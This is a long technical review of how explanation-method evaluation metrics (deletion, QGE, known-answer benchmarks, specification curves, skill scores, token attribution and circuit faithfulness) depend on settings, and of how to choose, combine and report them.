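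*Evaluate with the Inverse* proposes the Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) to distinguish such cases:

QGE = Ψ(e) − Ψ(e_inv)

Ψ is any metric for which higher is better, and e_inv contains the same attributions as e with their ranks reversed. For example, (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1), so the most important feature receives the lowest value. A QGE near zero means that the explanation's ranking is about as good as an average one, and a large positive QGE means that it is much better. Lower is better for pixel flipping, so the order of subtraction is reversed. The exact map has an area of 3.17 and its inverse has an area of 5.83, so the exact map's QGE is 2.67, calculated from the unrounded areas. The QGE is 0 for the input with equal contributions.

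For pixel flipping, this is the same calculation as symmetric relevance gain and has the same limits. The new idea is to apply the inverse to other metrics. The inverse does not help with Gini sparseness or entropy, because rearranging the attributions leaves both scores unchanged.

The usual alternative to QGE is to subtract the score of a random explanation. The paper compares the two approaches by scoring every possible feature ranking for five inputs from each of two small tables, one with 10 features (3,628,800 rankings) and one with nine. On the larger table, QGE put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original metric, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.70. On the smaller table, tau was 0.74. Matching this agreement by subtracting random scores took more than six random explanations for each explanation evaluated, while QGE needs one extra run of the metric.

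The advantage depends on drawing new random explanations for each explanation being tested. If an evaluator subtracted the score of one shared random map from every method's score on an image, the methods' ranking on that image would stay the same. A high tau means only that QGE preserves the original metric's ranking, including any mistakes in it.

On larger datasets, the gain in tau over a single random explanation varied with the metric and the unit of removal:

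| Metric and data | Gain in Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, ImageNet, large image patches | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Pixel flipping, ImageNet, single pixels | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Faithfulness estimate, ImageNet | 0.37 to 0.40 |
| Faithfulness correlation, ImageNet | 0.01 |
| Relevance mass accuracy, digits on photographic backgrounds | 0.50 |

The paper attributes the negligible gain for faithfulness correlation to that metric's instability. If the same explanation gets a very different score on each run, the score of its inverse adds little information.

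QGE also improved pixel flipping's meta-consistency on ImageNet, from 0.634 with a random control to 0.849, which is close to the realistic maximum. Most of the gain came from the response to disruption. This is probably because, when a model loses confidence in the original class, the pixel-flipping area shrinks regardless of the explanation, which looks like an improvement. The areas for the explanation and its inverse shrink together, so the gap between them shrinks too. The two localisation metrics barely benefited, and relevance rank accuracy, which measures how many of the top-ranked pixels lie inside the marked region, fell from 0.594 to 0.568.

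### Tests with a known answer

Artificial data let an evaluator compare explanations with a known answer. An influential example is *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a dataset of 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can redraw any bird without one of its parts. The training images include incomplete birds, so a missing wing is familiar to the network, whereas a black patch on a photograph would not be.

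Hesse and colleagues define a part's true importance as the drop in the model's output when that part disappears. They add up an explanation's attributions within each part and calculate the Spearman correlation ρ between these totals and the true values:

correctness = 1/2 + (average ρ)/2

An explanation unrelated to the truth scores about 0.5. Across 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, every method was weak on correctness. Many found the relevant parts but could not reliably show which mattered most. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network, but the ranking of other methods, such as RISE and Input×Gradient, changed with the network.

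Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach in 2026 to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, time series that trace the birds' outlines, and tables of three numbers. They used three metrics to compare explanations with the known answers. Similarity adds up the overlap between the importance an explanation assigns to each feature and that feature's true importance. A version of the area under the curve (AUC) measures how well an explanation separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the explanation's distribution of importance is from the true one. The table gives the results for silhouettes.

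| Explanation method | Similarity (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | **0.932** | **1.217** |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| DeepLIFT | **0.380** | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated Gradients | **0.380** | 0.510 | 1.905 |

LIME is the worst method by similarity but the best by the other two measures, so different measures can produce different rankings even when the correct answer is known. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME separates the bird from the background well but does not divide the importance correctly among the bird's parts. On the time series, however, RISE is the best method by all three measures.

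The definition of a correct explanation can also favour a method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the drop in output when its value decreases by 0.01, which is almost what a gradient measures. In the tabular test, the plain gradient had a similarity of 0.980 to the correct explanation, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.642. The formula behind their labels includes the term 0.5 sin(πx₁/2). At x₁ = 1, decreasing x₁ by 0.01 lowers this term by only 0.00006, but decreasing it to zero lowers it by 0.5. If they had defined importance by the larger change, a different method might have scored best.

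Both benchmarks mainly test explanation methods, but an evaluator can also use them to test a metric by checking whether it ranks explanations by how closely they match the known answer. In the three-feature example, when each map's attributions add up to 1, the exact map has a similarity of 1 to the truth, the flat map 0.78 and the single-feature map 0.56. Pixel flipping also puts the exact map first, but it ranks the single-feature map above the flat one. Whether pixel flipping passes this test therefore depends on how the evaluator compares explanations with the truth.

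Results from artificial data may not carry over to ordinary models. A deletion metric could pass on artificial birds whose parts can be removed cleanly, then fail on photographs where black patches confuse the network. Failing a simple test with a known answer is therefore more informative than passing one. Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset to a controlled laboratory experiment and argue that it is useful as long as explanation methods still struggle on it. They found that real backgrounds and textured parts hardly affected the results, and they recommend testing on natural images as well. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also describe their benchmark as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

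### Consistent metrics can measure different things

Hedström and colleagues state that a reliable metric need not be valid. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" is too incomplete a requirement to determine a single correct metric. They examine two measures for explanations that select a set of important features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when only the selected features remain, so a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features are removed, so a larger drop is better.

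Suppose a bird classifier's output is 0.6 if the beak or the wings are visible, plus 0.3 if the tail is visible. The full bird scores 0.9. One explanation selects the beak and another selects the tail.

| Explanation | Output with only this part | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this part | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.9 | 0 |
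| Tail | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.3** |

The beak provides more of the evidence by itself, but the model doesn't need it because it can use the wings instead. Both measures describe the model correctly, yet they rank the explanations in opposite orders. Each would give the same result on every run, so no reliability test could show which one to use.

Shanklin and colleagues suggest that an evaluator should state which inputs a metric compares, which model responses count as good, and how the results are combined, then justify each choice by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices US lenders must send rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others.

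## How should several metrics and settings be run, combined and reported?

An evaluator should choose the metrics and settings before seeing any results, score every explanation method under every configuration, and report all the rankings. Combining the rankings adds little if the same method comes first in all of them. If the top method varies, the rule for combining the rankings can determine which method looks best, so the evaluator has to justify that rule too.

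### Start with the decision

Suppose a hospital wants to show its radiologists a heatmap next to each prediction from a pneumonia classifier, and must choose among three explanation methods. The radiologists want to know which parts of the X-ray the classifier used, so faithfulness matters most. Robustness matters too, because two scans taken a minute apart should produce similar heatmaps. Localisation is less suitable, because it would penalise a heatmap that correctly showed the classifier relying on a marker in the corner of the scan.

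Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend deciding whether explanations should be true to the model or to the data. When two features are highly correlated, a model may use only one of them and switch to the other after retraining. Explanations that reflect this switch describe each model correctly, but they could mislead a researcher who wants to know which features are related to a disease.

The evaluator can then choose one or two metrics for each property, avoiding pairs that rank explanations almost identically. The guidelines advise reading the paper that introduced each metric, because its designers may have had a different task in mind. They also warn that the metrics' designers have not checked the toolkit's versions. Papers often omit the code or settings, and sometimes the formula, so two toolkits could compute different scores for metrics with the same name.

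### How statisticians handle the same problem

Researchers who analyse survey or laboratory data face a similar choice of settings. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three ways to measure a variable, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two ways to estimate them. This makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible analyses of the same data, and a traditional paper reports one of them. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible ones, or a sample of them, and reports how the results vary.

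Short and colleagues call an analysis defensible if it could pass peer review on its own. Two defensible analyses are equivalent if a researcher can treat them as interchangeable, for example because they measure the same thing with similar precision. In a memory test, the share of correct answers and a score that corrects for a habit of answering "yes" are both defensible but not equivalent, because they measure different things. Nettle's *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy* likewise excludes analyses that change the question.

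This distinction matters for explanation metrics because faithfulness and complexity are different properties, so it makes little sense to average them as if they were repeated measurements of one quantity. Even two masking rules for the same metric may not be equivalent. In the earlier bank example, masking with zeros and masking with averages explained different things.

Settings that are reasonable separately may be unreasonable together. For example, given Blücher and colleagues' results on superpixels, an evaluator might accept a grey fill and small superpixels individually but exclude the combination. Short and colleagues recommend recording every exclusion and the reason for it.

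A specification curve can display such results. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes three steps: choosing justified, valid and non-redundant analyses, plotting all their results, and testing them jointly. The plot usually arranges the results from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. For explanation methods, each point's height could be the difference between two methods' scores. If all the points below zero were marked in the "blur" row, a reader would see at once that the masking rule reverses the ranking.

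*Specification curve analysis* examined three published findings and found one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. The joint test is needed because some analyses will produce an effect by chance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* describes a study of birth order in which about 10% of the analyses found a significant effect. The researchers shuffled people's birth positions 500 times and reran the analyses on each shuffled dataset to see how many significant effects to expect by chance.

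An evaluator could adapt this test by shuffling the methods' names within each image, using the same shuffle for every configuration of that image. Suppose method A wins 10 of 12 configurations, but some method wins at least 10 in only 5 of 500 shuffled datasets. The result is then unlikely to be an accident of which images the evaluator used. Treating the 12 configurations as independent trials would exaggerate the evidence, because they all use the same images. Even a significant result doesn't show that the metric is valid, since a bias shared by all the configurations could produce it.

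### Fix the configurations in advance

The Quantus guidelines list three settings that usually affect results significantly: how the metric perturbs the input, whether and how it normalises the attributions, and whether it keeps their signs. For its main faithfulness metric, the hospital might choose three fills (an average healthy scan, blur and noise), two removal orders and two step sizes, which makes 12 configurations. It would keep the signs in all 12 if its radiologists will see evidence for and against pneumonia in different colours.

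Each option needs a written reason that does not depend on which method it favours. "Other papers use it" is a weak reason, because Wickstrøm and colleagues stress that the feasible set of options should depend on how the model being tested responds. Before comparing explanation methods, the evaluator can check this response in a pilot study on separate images, for example by masking random regions and measuring how quickly the classifier loses confidence.

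The plan should also include control explanations and specify what the evaluator will do if they score well. A new random map for each image is a useful control for faithfulness. If no real method beats it under some configuration, the evaluator can reasonably exclude that configuration. If two methods beat it and the third does not, the problem probably lies more with the third method than with the configuration, and excluding the configuration would hide that weakness. The evaluator can also use a reliability test such as MetaQuantus as a further filter, if they set the threshold beforehand.

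Registering a plan with only one configuration would stop the evaluator from switching settings after a disappointing result, but it wouldn't show whether another reasonable setting reverses the ranking. A plan with many configurations can also be biased. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) points out that researchers can still add or omit analyses selectively, and proposes asking a wider group to suggest analyses. In a comparison of explanation methods, the evaluator could invite each method's developers to nominate configurations.

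### Run the full grid or a random sample

Quantus has an `evaluate` function that takes a list of metrics and a list of explanation methods and scores every combination. It treats each configuration as a separate metric, so the hospital could enter deletion with blur and deletion with noise as two items. But the number of items that measure a property should not determine that property's weight. The toolkit's example lists max-sensitivity with 10 samples, max-sensitivity with 20 samples, and region perturbation. Averaging ranks over all three would give robustness twice the weight of faithfulness, although the two max-sensitivity configurations are almost the same.

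A Quantus tutorial scores four explanation methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 configurations of faithfulness correlation, covering every combination of two masking rules, three subset sizes and two types of correlation. The table shows how many configurations ranked each method first, second, third or fourth.

| Method | Lowest score | Second lowest | Second highest | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
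| Saliency | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GradientSHAP | 0 | 3 | 3 | **6** |

Occlusion took each rank equally often, so an evaluator who tested only one configuration could have reported any rank for it. Saliency's result is clearer because it never had the highest score. Higher is better for this metric, but the tutorial assigns rank 1 to the lowest score and labels it "1st" in the chart, so a reader could easily mistake Saliency for the winner.

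Quantus' *Tutorial*, an older script with 60 configurations, contains a different mistake. It stores both types of correlation under the same label, so it ranks eight scores together instead of four. The ranks of four methods must add up to 10 in every configuration, so a quick check of their sum would catch this.

Some grids are too large to run in full. Five settings with four options each make 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations. Changing one setting at a time from a default would need only 16, but it can miss reversals that occur only when two settings change together. A random sample of the whole grid can find these. Sampling 60 configurations gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a reversal that affects 5% of the grid. Short and colleagues list a Python tool for drawing such samples.

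### Separate the images from the configurations

A ranking can change because the configuration changed or because the evaluator happened to use different images. To distinguish these, the evaluator can subtract method B's score from method A's on each image, then average the differences separately for each configuration. The standard error of that average is:

SE = s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of images. With s = 0.2 and 100 images, the standard error is 0.02. If A leads by 0.06 with noise and trails by 0.06 with blur, both differences are three standard errors from zero, and changing the masking rule probably reverses the ranking. If A leads by 0.01 with noise and trails by 0.01 with blur, the ranking also reverses, but the evaluator has not found a clear difference under either rule.

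Using more images shrinks the standard error but doesn't remove a reversal caused by the settings. With 10,000 images, the standard error would fall to 0.002, and A would still lead with noise and trail with blur. A small error bar from one configuration therefore shows only that the result would be similar on other images.

Metrics that use random numbers add a third source of variation. The 12-configuration tutorial draws only ten subsets of pixels per image for each correlation. A correlation between ten pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of 0.33, so an average over 200 images still varies by about 0.02 from run to run. In one configuration, Saliency scored 0.020 and Integrated Gradients 0.081. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.033, and the gap is less than twice that. Some of the changes in rank may be noise, and rerunning each configuration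 with new random seeds would help to show how many.

The evaluator needs each image's score to do any of this. The example call to Quantus' `evaluate` function averages over the images, but calling a metric directly can return the individual scores. These also show how often each method does best on a single image, which matters to a radiologist who looks at one scan at a time.

### Five rules, four answers

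Suppose the evaluator compares methods A, B and C under six configurations. The first three fill removed pixels with noise, and the last three use blur. Higher scores are better. For simplicity, each method's score stays the same within each group of three.

| Configurations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3, noise | 0.30 (1st) | 0.28 (2nd) | 0.26 (3rd) |
| 4 to 6, blur | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.50 (2nd) | 0.70 (1st) |

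The next table combines these results in five ways. The last column shows what happens after the evaluator adds a near-duplicate of configuration 1, such as noise with a slightly different step size.

| Rule | A | B | C | A, B, C with the near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.35 | 0.39 | **0.48** | 0.34, 0.37, **0.45** |
| Mean rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | **1.86**, 2, 2.14 |
| Share of configurations won | **50%** | 0% | **50%** | **57%**, 0%, 43% |
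| Worst rank | 3 | **2** | 3 | 3, **2**, 3 |
| Worst score | **0.30** | 0.28 | 0.26 | **0.30**, 0.28, 0.26 |

C has the best mean score because blur spreads the scores further apart than noise does. A mean score gives the most influence to the configurations with the largest gaps, so it is suitable only when a difference of 0.1 means the same thing in all of them. Ranks avoid this problem, and Mean Resilience Rank is one way to average them. But a mean rank treats a lead of 0.02 the same as a lead of 0.20. Here all three methods have a mean rank of 2, which hides that A and C depend entirely on the masking rule while B does not.

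Adding the near-duplicate gives A the best mean rank, 1.86 against 2 and 2.14 for the others, although the evaluator has learned almost nothing new. It also breaks the tie in the share of configurations won. One remedy is to average ranks within each masking rule first and then across the rules. A then averages 1 with noise and 3 with blur, so its overall mean stays at 2 however many noise configurations there are.

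Choosing by worst rank favours B, which never comes last. This rule is sensible for a hospital that wants to avoid a poor method and cannot tell which masking rule is right. But one faulty configuration can determine a method's worst rank, so the rule depends heavily on excluding such configurations beforehand. Choosing by worst score is harder to justify here because all three methods score worst with noise, so the results with blur don't affect the choice.

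No rule can remove the disagreement in this example. The most informative report would show that A ranks first with noise, C ranks first with blur, and B ranks second throughout.

### Combining different properties

When metrics measure different properties, an evaluator can start by discarding any method that another method equals or beats on every property and clearly beats on at least one. The remaining methods form the Pareto front. This requires no weights, and near-duplicate metrics rarely affect the result.

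Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes using this approach for counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for a model to make a different decision. Measures of their quality often conflict. For example, the smallest change that would get a loan approved may describe an applicant unlike any real one. Stefanowski and his co-workers generate explanations with several methods and keep the Pareto front. If it is still too large, they use what they call the Ideal Point Method, choosing the explanation closest to an imaginary one that has the best value on every measure.

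The Pareto front often discards very little. If two methods were ranked at random on five unrelated properties, one would beat the other on all five only about 6% of the time. The front can also keep useless explanations. In the earlier three-feature example, each map was best on one of the three metrics, so all three maps stay on the front, including the flat one.

The Ideal Point Method doesn't fully solve this. If each metric is rescaled so that the best of the three maps scores 0 and the worst scores 1, the exact map is 1.01 from the ideal, the single-feature map 1.03 and the flat map 1.41, so the exact map barely wins. Removing the flat map and rescaling again puts the exact map at 1.00 and the single-feature map at 1.41, a clear win for the exact map even though neither map has changed. It therefore seems better to set a minimum standard for faithfulness before comparing the other properties.

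### Skill scores in climate science

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) give a worked example of using several metrics to choose an explanation method. They trained two neural networks to identify which decade between 1920 and 2080 a simulated global temperature map came from. For the simpler network, they compared nine explanation methods on five properties, measuring each property with two metrics.

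The metrics have different scales, and some are better when low. Bommer and colleagues therefore converted each score into a skill score, which weather forecasters use to measure improvement over a simple reference forecast:

S = (q − q_ref) / (q_best − q_ref)

Here q is the method's score, q_ref is the score of a random explanation and q_best is the best possible score. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to a random explanation, and a negative skill is worse than a random explanation. For example, random maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a Gini sparseness of about 0.33, so a method with a sparseness of 0.60 has a skill of (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.40.

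Bommer and colleagues designed the reference to do badly. For robustness, they drew a new random map every time the input changed. For the randomisation metrics, they kept the same map, because a good explanation should change in those tests. A map that changes completely every time is easy to beat on robustness, and all nine methods had a robustness skill between 0.85 and 0.93, so this property did little to distinguish them.

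Skill scores from different metrics are also not fully comparable. Suppose an explanation spreads its attribution evenly over one tenth of the map's 13,680 grid points and is zero elsewhere. Its sparseness is 0.90, which is a skill of 0.85. Its entropy is 7.22, compared with 9.33 for a random map and 0 for a perfect score, so its skill on entropy complexity is only 0.23. Bommer and colleagues found much lower skill on entropy than on sparseness and attributed this to noisy climate data. Noise may contribute, but the formulas alone could produce a large gap.

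To choose a method, Bommer and colleagues first decided that their task required explanations that were stable across simulations, concise, faithful and sensitive to the network's weights. They then calculated the skill scores and compared the methods on a chart with one axis for each property. They selected a version of LRP that keeps both positive and negative evidence, although input times gradient and Integrated Gradients were similarly suitable. Because this version of LRP did less well on randomisation, they suggested using SmoothGrad alongside it. They kept the scores separate rather than combining them into one total, so readers can see the chosen method's weaknesses.

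The study used several metrics but only one configuration of each, so its error bars, based on 50 maps for most metrics, do not include the effect of the settings. Bommer and colleagues warn that faithfulness results depend strongly on the masking value, and they recommend uniform noise for standardised weather data. Repeating the faithfulness tests with another masking rule would have shown whether LRP's advantage depended on that choice.

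### When averaging is wrong

Varying a setting is useful when the evaluator has no good reason to prefer one value. If one value clearly fits the question, averaging its results with those from other values makes the answer worse.

In the bank example, a customer might ask where the 5 points in their score came from. Masking with zeros fits this question, and it favours the explanation that ranks income first. But if the evaluator averages the deletion areas from the two masking rules, that explanation gets 2.75 and the other gets 2.25. Lower is better, so the evaluator would choose the wrong explanation for this customer. The same average would happen to give the right choice for a customer who asked how they differ from a typical applicant.

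If the hospital's radiologists want to know what makes a scan look different from a healthy one, an average healthy scan is the natural fill, provided that the classifier can process the result normally. The evaluator should report the result from this fill as the main one and the results from blur and noise separately as checks. If the ranking changes under blur, the evaluator should investigate why rather than average the results.

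An evaluator who claims that one setting fits should say so before seeing the scores. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator chose it because it fits or because it gave the desired winner.

### How much computing it takes

Wickstrøm and colleagues' test on MNIST used three explanation methods, 1,000 images and 18 configurations. Removing 14, 28 or 56 of an image's 784 pixels at a time takes 56, 28 or 14 steps, and each step requires one model evaluation. The three masking rules and two normalisation options make six versions of each step size. The total is:

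6 × (56 + 28 + 14) × 3 × 1,000 = 1,764,000 model evaluations

This is manageable for a small digit classifier. The ImageNet test used a larger network and needed about 1.41 million evaluations for 100 photographs, because each photograph has 64 times as many pixels as a digit image.

Much of this work is avoidable. If normalisation doesn't affect the deletion score, as seems likely here, dropping it halves the MNIST total to 882,000 evaluations. The step sizes also overlap, because removing 14 pixels twice gives the same image as removing 28 once if the replacement values are the same. The evaluator can therefore run only the smallest step and read the other two curves from every second and every fourth point. This takes 3 × 56 × 3,000 = 504,000 evaluations, less than a third of the original number, and still covers every distinct configuration.

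Comparing all methods on the same images saves more. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across images, and two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.13 on shared images and 0.42 on separate ones. Shared images therefore give the same precision with about a tenth as many images per method.

Robustness metrics take more computation because each neighbour needs a new explanation. Pereira and colleagues used 20 neighbours and 200 samples per Kernel SHAP explanation, which takes about 4,000 model evaluations for one row of data. The evaluator should store these explanations and reuse them to calculate average sensitivity, max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate.

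If the budget is still too small, using fewer images is usually better than using fewer masking rules. The standard error shows how much precision the evaluator has lost by using fewer images, but the results can't show a reversal under a rule the evaluator never tried.

### What to report

The evaluator should report the ranking and scores for every configuration, including any they excluded, and give the reason for each exclusion. They should also publish the scores for individual images, the results of the controls, and the date they fixed the plan. They should record default settings too, because these may change between versions of a toolkit. In Quantus, `get_params` lists a metric's settings.

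In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed a standard form for some of this information, the XAI Evaluation Card. It is for papers that introduce a new metric and has 12 fields in four sections:

- Identity: the metric's name, the properties it measures, and whether the test involves people
- Scope and context: the type of model and data, and the metric's assumptions
- Implementation and validation: available code, evidence that the metric works, known failures, and how a method could get a good score without being a better explanation
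- Relationships and limitations: similar metrics, what to do when they disagree, and when not to use the metric

The field on disagreement is especially useful because authors must state there which property takes priority and why. In their completed card for deletion, Gipiškis and Kurasova give deletion priority over insertion when the user strictly needs to know which features the model cannot do without, as in a safety audit. Someone who wants to know which features are sufficient could reasonably choose insertion instead.

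The card has no separate field for a metric's settings or for whether higher scores are better. The lack of a field for score direction causes confusion in the completed example, which includes a warning that a method could unfairly achieve a "high" deletion score, although low scores are good in the original definition. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe the card as a minimal standard that does not settle which properties explanations should have. A study that uses existing metrics could attach their cards and add a table listing every configuration, the direction of its score and the ranking it produced.

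## Does the problem also arise for explanations of language models?

The same problem affects explanations of language models, including kinds of explanation that image researchers rarely use. Changing the test has reversed the ranking of two token-attribution methods, moved a circuit's score from above 100% to below 0%, and made a metric for sparse autoencoders give higher scores to the worse ones. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and data attribution has the least evidence.

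### Token attributions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token attribution gives each token a number for its importance to the output. Evaluators often score these attributions with sufficiency, the drop in the model's output when only the tokens rated most important remain (smaller is better), and comprehensiveness, the drop when those tokens are removed (larger is better). *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages each score over four shares of tokens, from 5% to 50%, so that the result doesn't depend on a single share.

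The evaluator still has to choose how to remove a token. Deleting it shortens the text and moves later tokens to new positions. Replacing it with a mask or padding token keeps the length the same, but the model may never have learned what such a token means in the middle of a sentence. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead blocks the model's attention to the token, which leaves the positions and tokenization unchanged.

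Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this choice matters. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using 500 texts per task. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts, which they call retrieval infill. They then measured how much of the prediction survived:

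retained share = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

The win rate is how often the method's tokens retained more than a random set of the same size, so 50% is chance level. The table compares a method based on attention weights with one based on gradients. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. SST-2 consists of short film reviews. The GPT-2 results come from a smaller test of 100 texts.

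| Model and task | What happens to the other tokens | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Deleted | **86.4%** | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Retrieval infill | 42.6% | **83.4%** |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | Deleted | **59.8%** | 52.8% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | "Unknown word" token | 12.9% | **22.0%** |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | Padding token | 13.4% | **21.6%** |

The ranking of the two methods reverses on both models, but the Llama result is more worrying. On Llama, the methods were nearly tied under deletion. Under masking, attention fell below chance while the gradient's score hardly changed. On GPT-2, the special tokens made both methods do far worse than random. Basu and Chakraborty consider the outputs degenerate and do not use masking for their main tests, so an evaluator could reasonably exclude those two rows.

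Switching from deletion to infill moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. Whether the win rate rose or fell also depended on the text. For Llama 3.2 on long film reviews, infill raised it from 71.3% to 91.8%, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged fragment.

Changing the share of tokens kept can also reverse the ranking of the methods. On German text with GPT-2, the gradient scored 54.5% and attention 47.2% when Basu and Chakraborty kept 10% of the tokens, but attention scored 52.7% and the gradient 46.2% when they kept 20%. Rewording the prompt had a similar effect on SST-2, where attention led by 10.7 points with the standard prompt and trailed by 11.8 with a shorter one. GPT-2 classified only 52% and 59% of the reviews correctly with these prompts, so the predictions being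 explained were often little more than guesses.

Comparing explanations with random ones can also change what a high score means. Basu and Chakraborty applied comprehensiveness to the reasoning steps that larger models write before answering. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of questions, the steps had a high score of 0.95, but removing almost any steps damaged the answer, and the steps' win rate against random ones was only 19%.

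### Hidden differences in how much text changes

Two token attributions can get different scores because the test removes a different amount of text for each. This happens with "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which treat each attribution as a probability. If a token has an attribution of 0.9, the sufficiency test has a 90% chance of keeping it, and the comprehensiveness test has a 90% chance of removing it.

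Suppose method A gives two words attributions of 0.9 and 0.5, and method B gives them 0.81 and 0.25. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but A keeps 1.4 words on average and B keeps 1.06. A can therefore score better on sufficiency just because the model receives more text. A also removes more text in the comprehensiveness test, which can improve that score too.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct this by raising each attribution sᵢ to a power α:

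(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and π is the average share to keep. For each method, the evaluator finds the α that gives the chosen π. In the example, α = 1/2 turns B's attributions into A's, so the difference disappears. Huang and Chan vary π across its whole range. In their tests on Llama and Mistral models, their own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

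Comparing two models raises a further problem, because they may divide the same text into tokens differently. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this for DNA models. The deletion test replaces DNA letters with "N". One model, DNABERT-2, groups letters into longer tokens, and replacing 20 to 50 letters breaks up these groups, increasing the number of tokens by 28% to 67%. Its deletion score therefore reflects both the loss of evidence and the change in tokenization.

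*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods under identical perturbations. This is fairer than giving each method its own test, but the DNA example shows that the same change to the text may not be the same change for two models. Using identical perturbations also cannot reveal a reversal like the one on Llama 3.2. Averaging over several kinds of removal, as *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) does, cannot reveal one either unless the evaluator also reports each result separately.

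### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers believe performs a particular task. The best-studied example is in GPT-2 and completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the correct name, "Mary". Many of the circuit's components are attention heads, which move information between tokens.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied a common way to find such components. Activation patching has three steps:

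1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations, which are the numbers its components produce.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that should change the answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but restore one component's original activation. If the original answer returns, that component probably matters.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways, by adding random noise to key words and by replacing those words with similar ones. For prompts about facts, the results with noise suggested that the relevant computation was concentrated in certain layers of GPT-2 XL, with a peak two to five times as high as with word replacement. In the "John and Mary" task, the two methods also identified different sets of attention heads.

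The output measure also mattered. Some heads push the model towards the wrong name, so restoring them should lower the probability of "Mary". But after word replacement that probability was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a drop of 0.027. One harmful head caused a drop of only 0.022, so it went undetected. They did detect it using the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", which can keep falling when the probability is near zero.

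### Scoring a circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by replacing the activations outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. For the GPT-2 circuit, the score is the remaining logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

The replacement value determines what information the test removes. Suppose a component's activation is 11 on the current prompt, 10 on average and 8 on another prompt. Setting it to zero changes it by 11, and setting it to the average changes it by 1. Using the value from the other prompt, which researchers call resampling, changes it by 3. Using the average or a resampled value mostly preserves information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, while setting the activation to zero removes it.

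The evaluator must also decide whether to cut nodes or edges. A node is a component, and replacing its output affects every later component that uses it. An edge is one connection between two components, so replacing the activation there affects only the receiving component.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices for the GPT-2 circuit. The circuit's discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%, which they measured by replacing the activations of nodes with averages at particular token positions. Cutting edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% at the same positions. Scores were generally lower with resampled activations than with averages, and lower when activations were replaced at every position rather than at particular ones. Some combinations gave scores below 0%,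 which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

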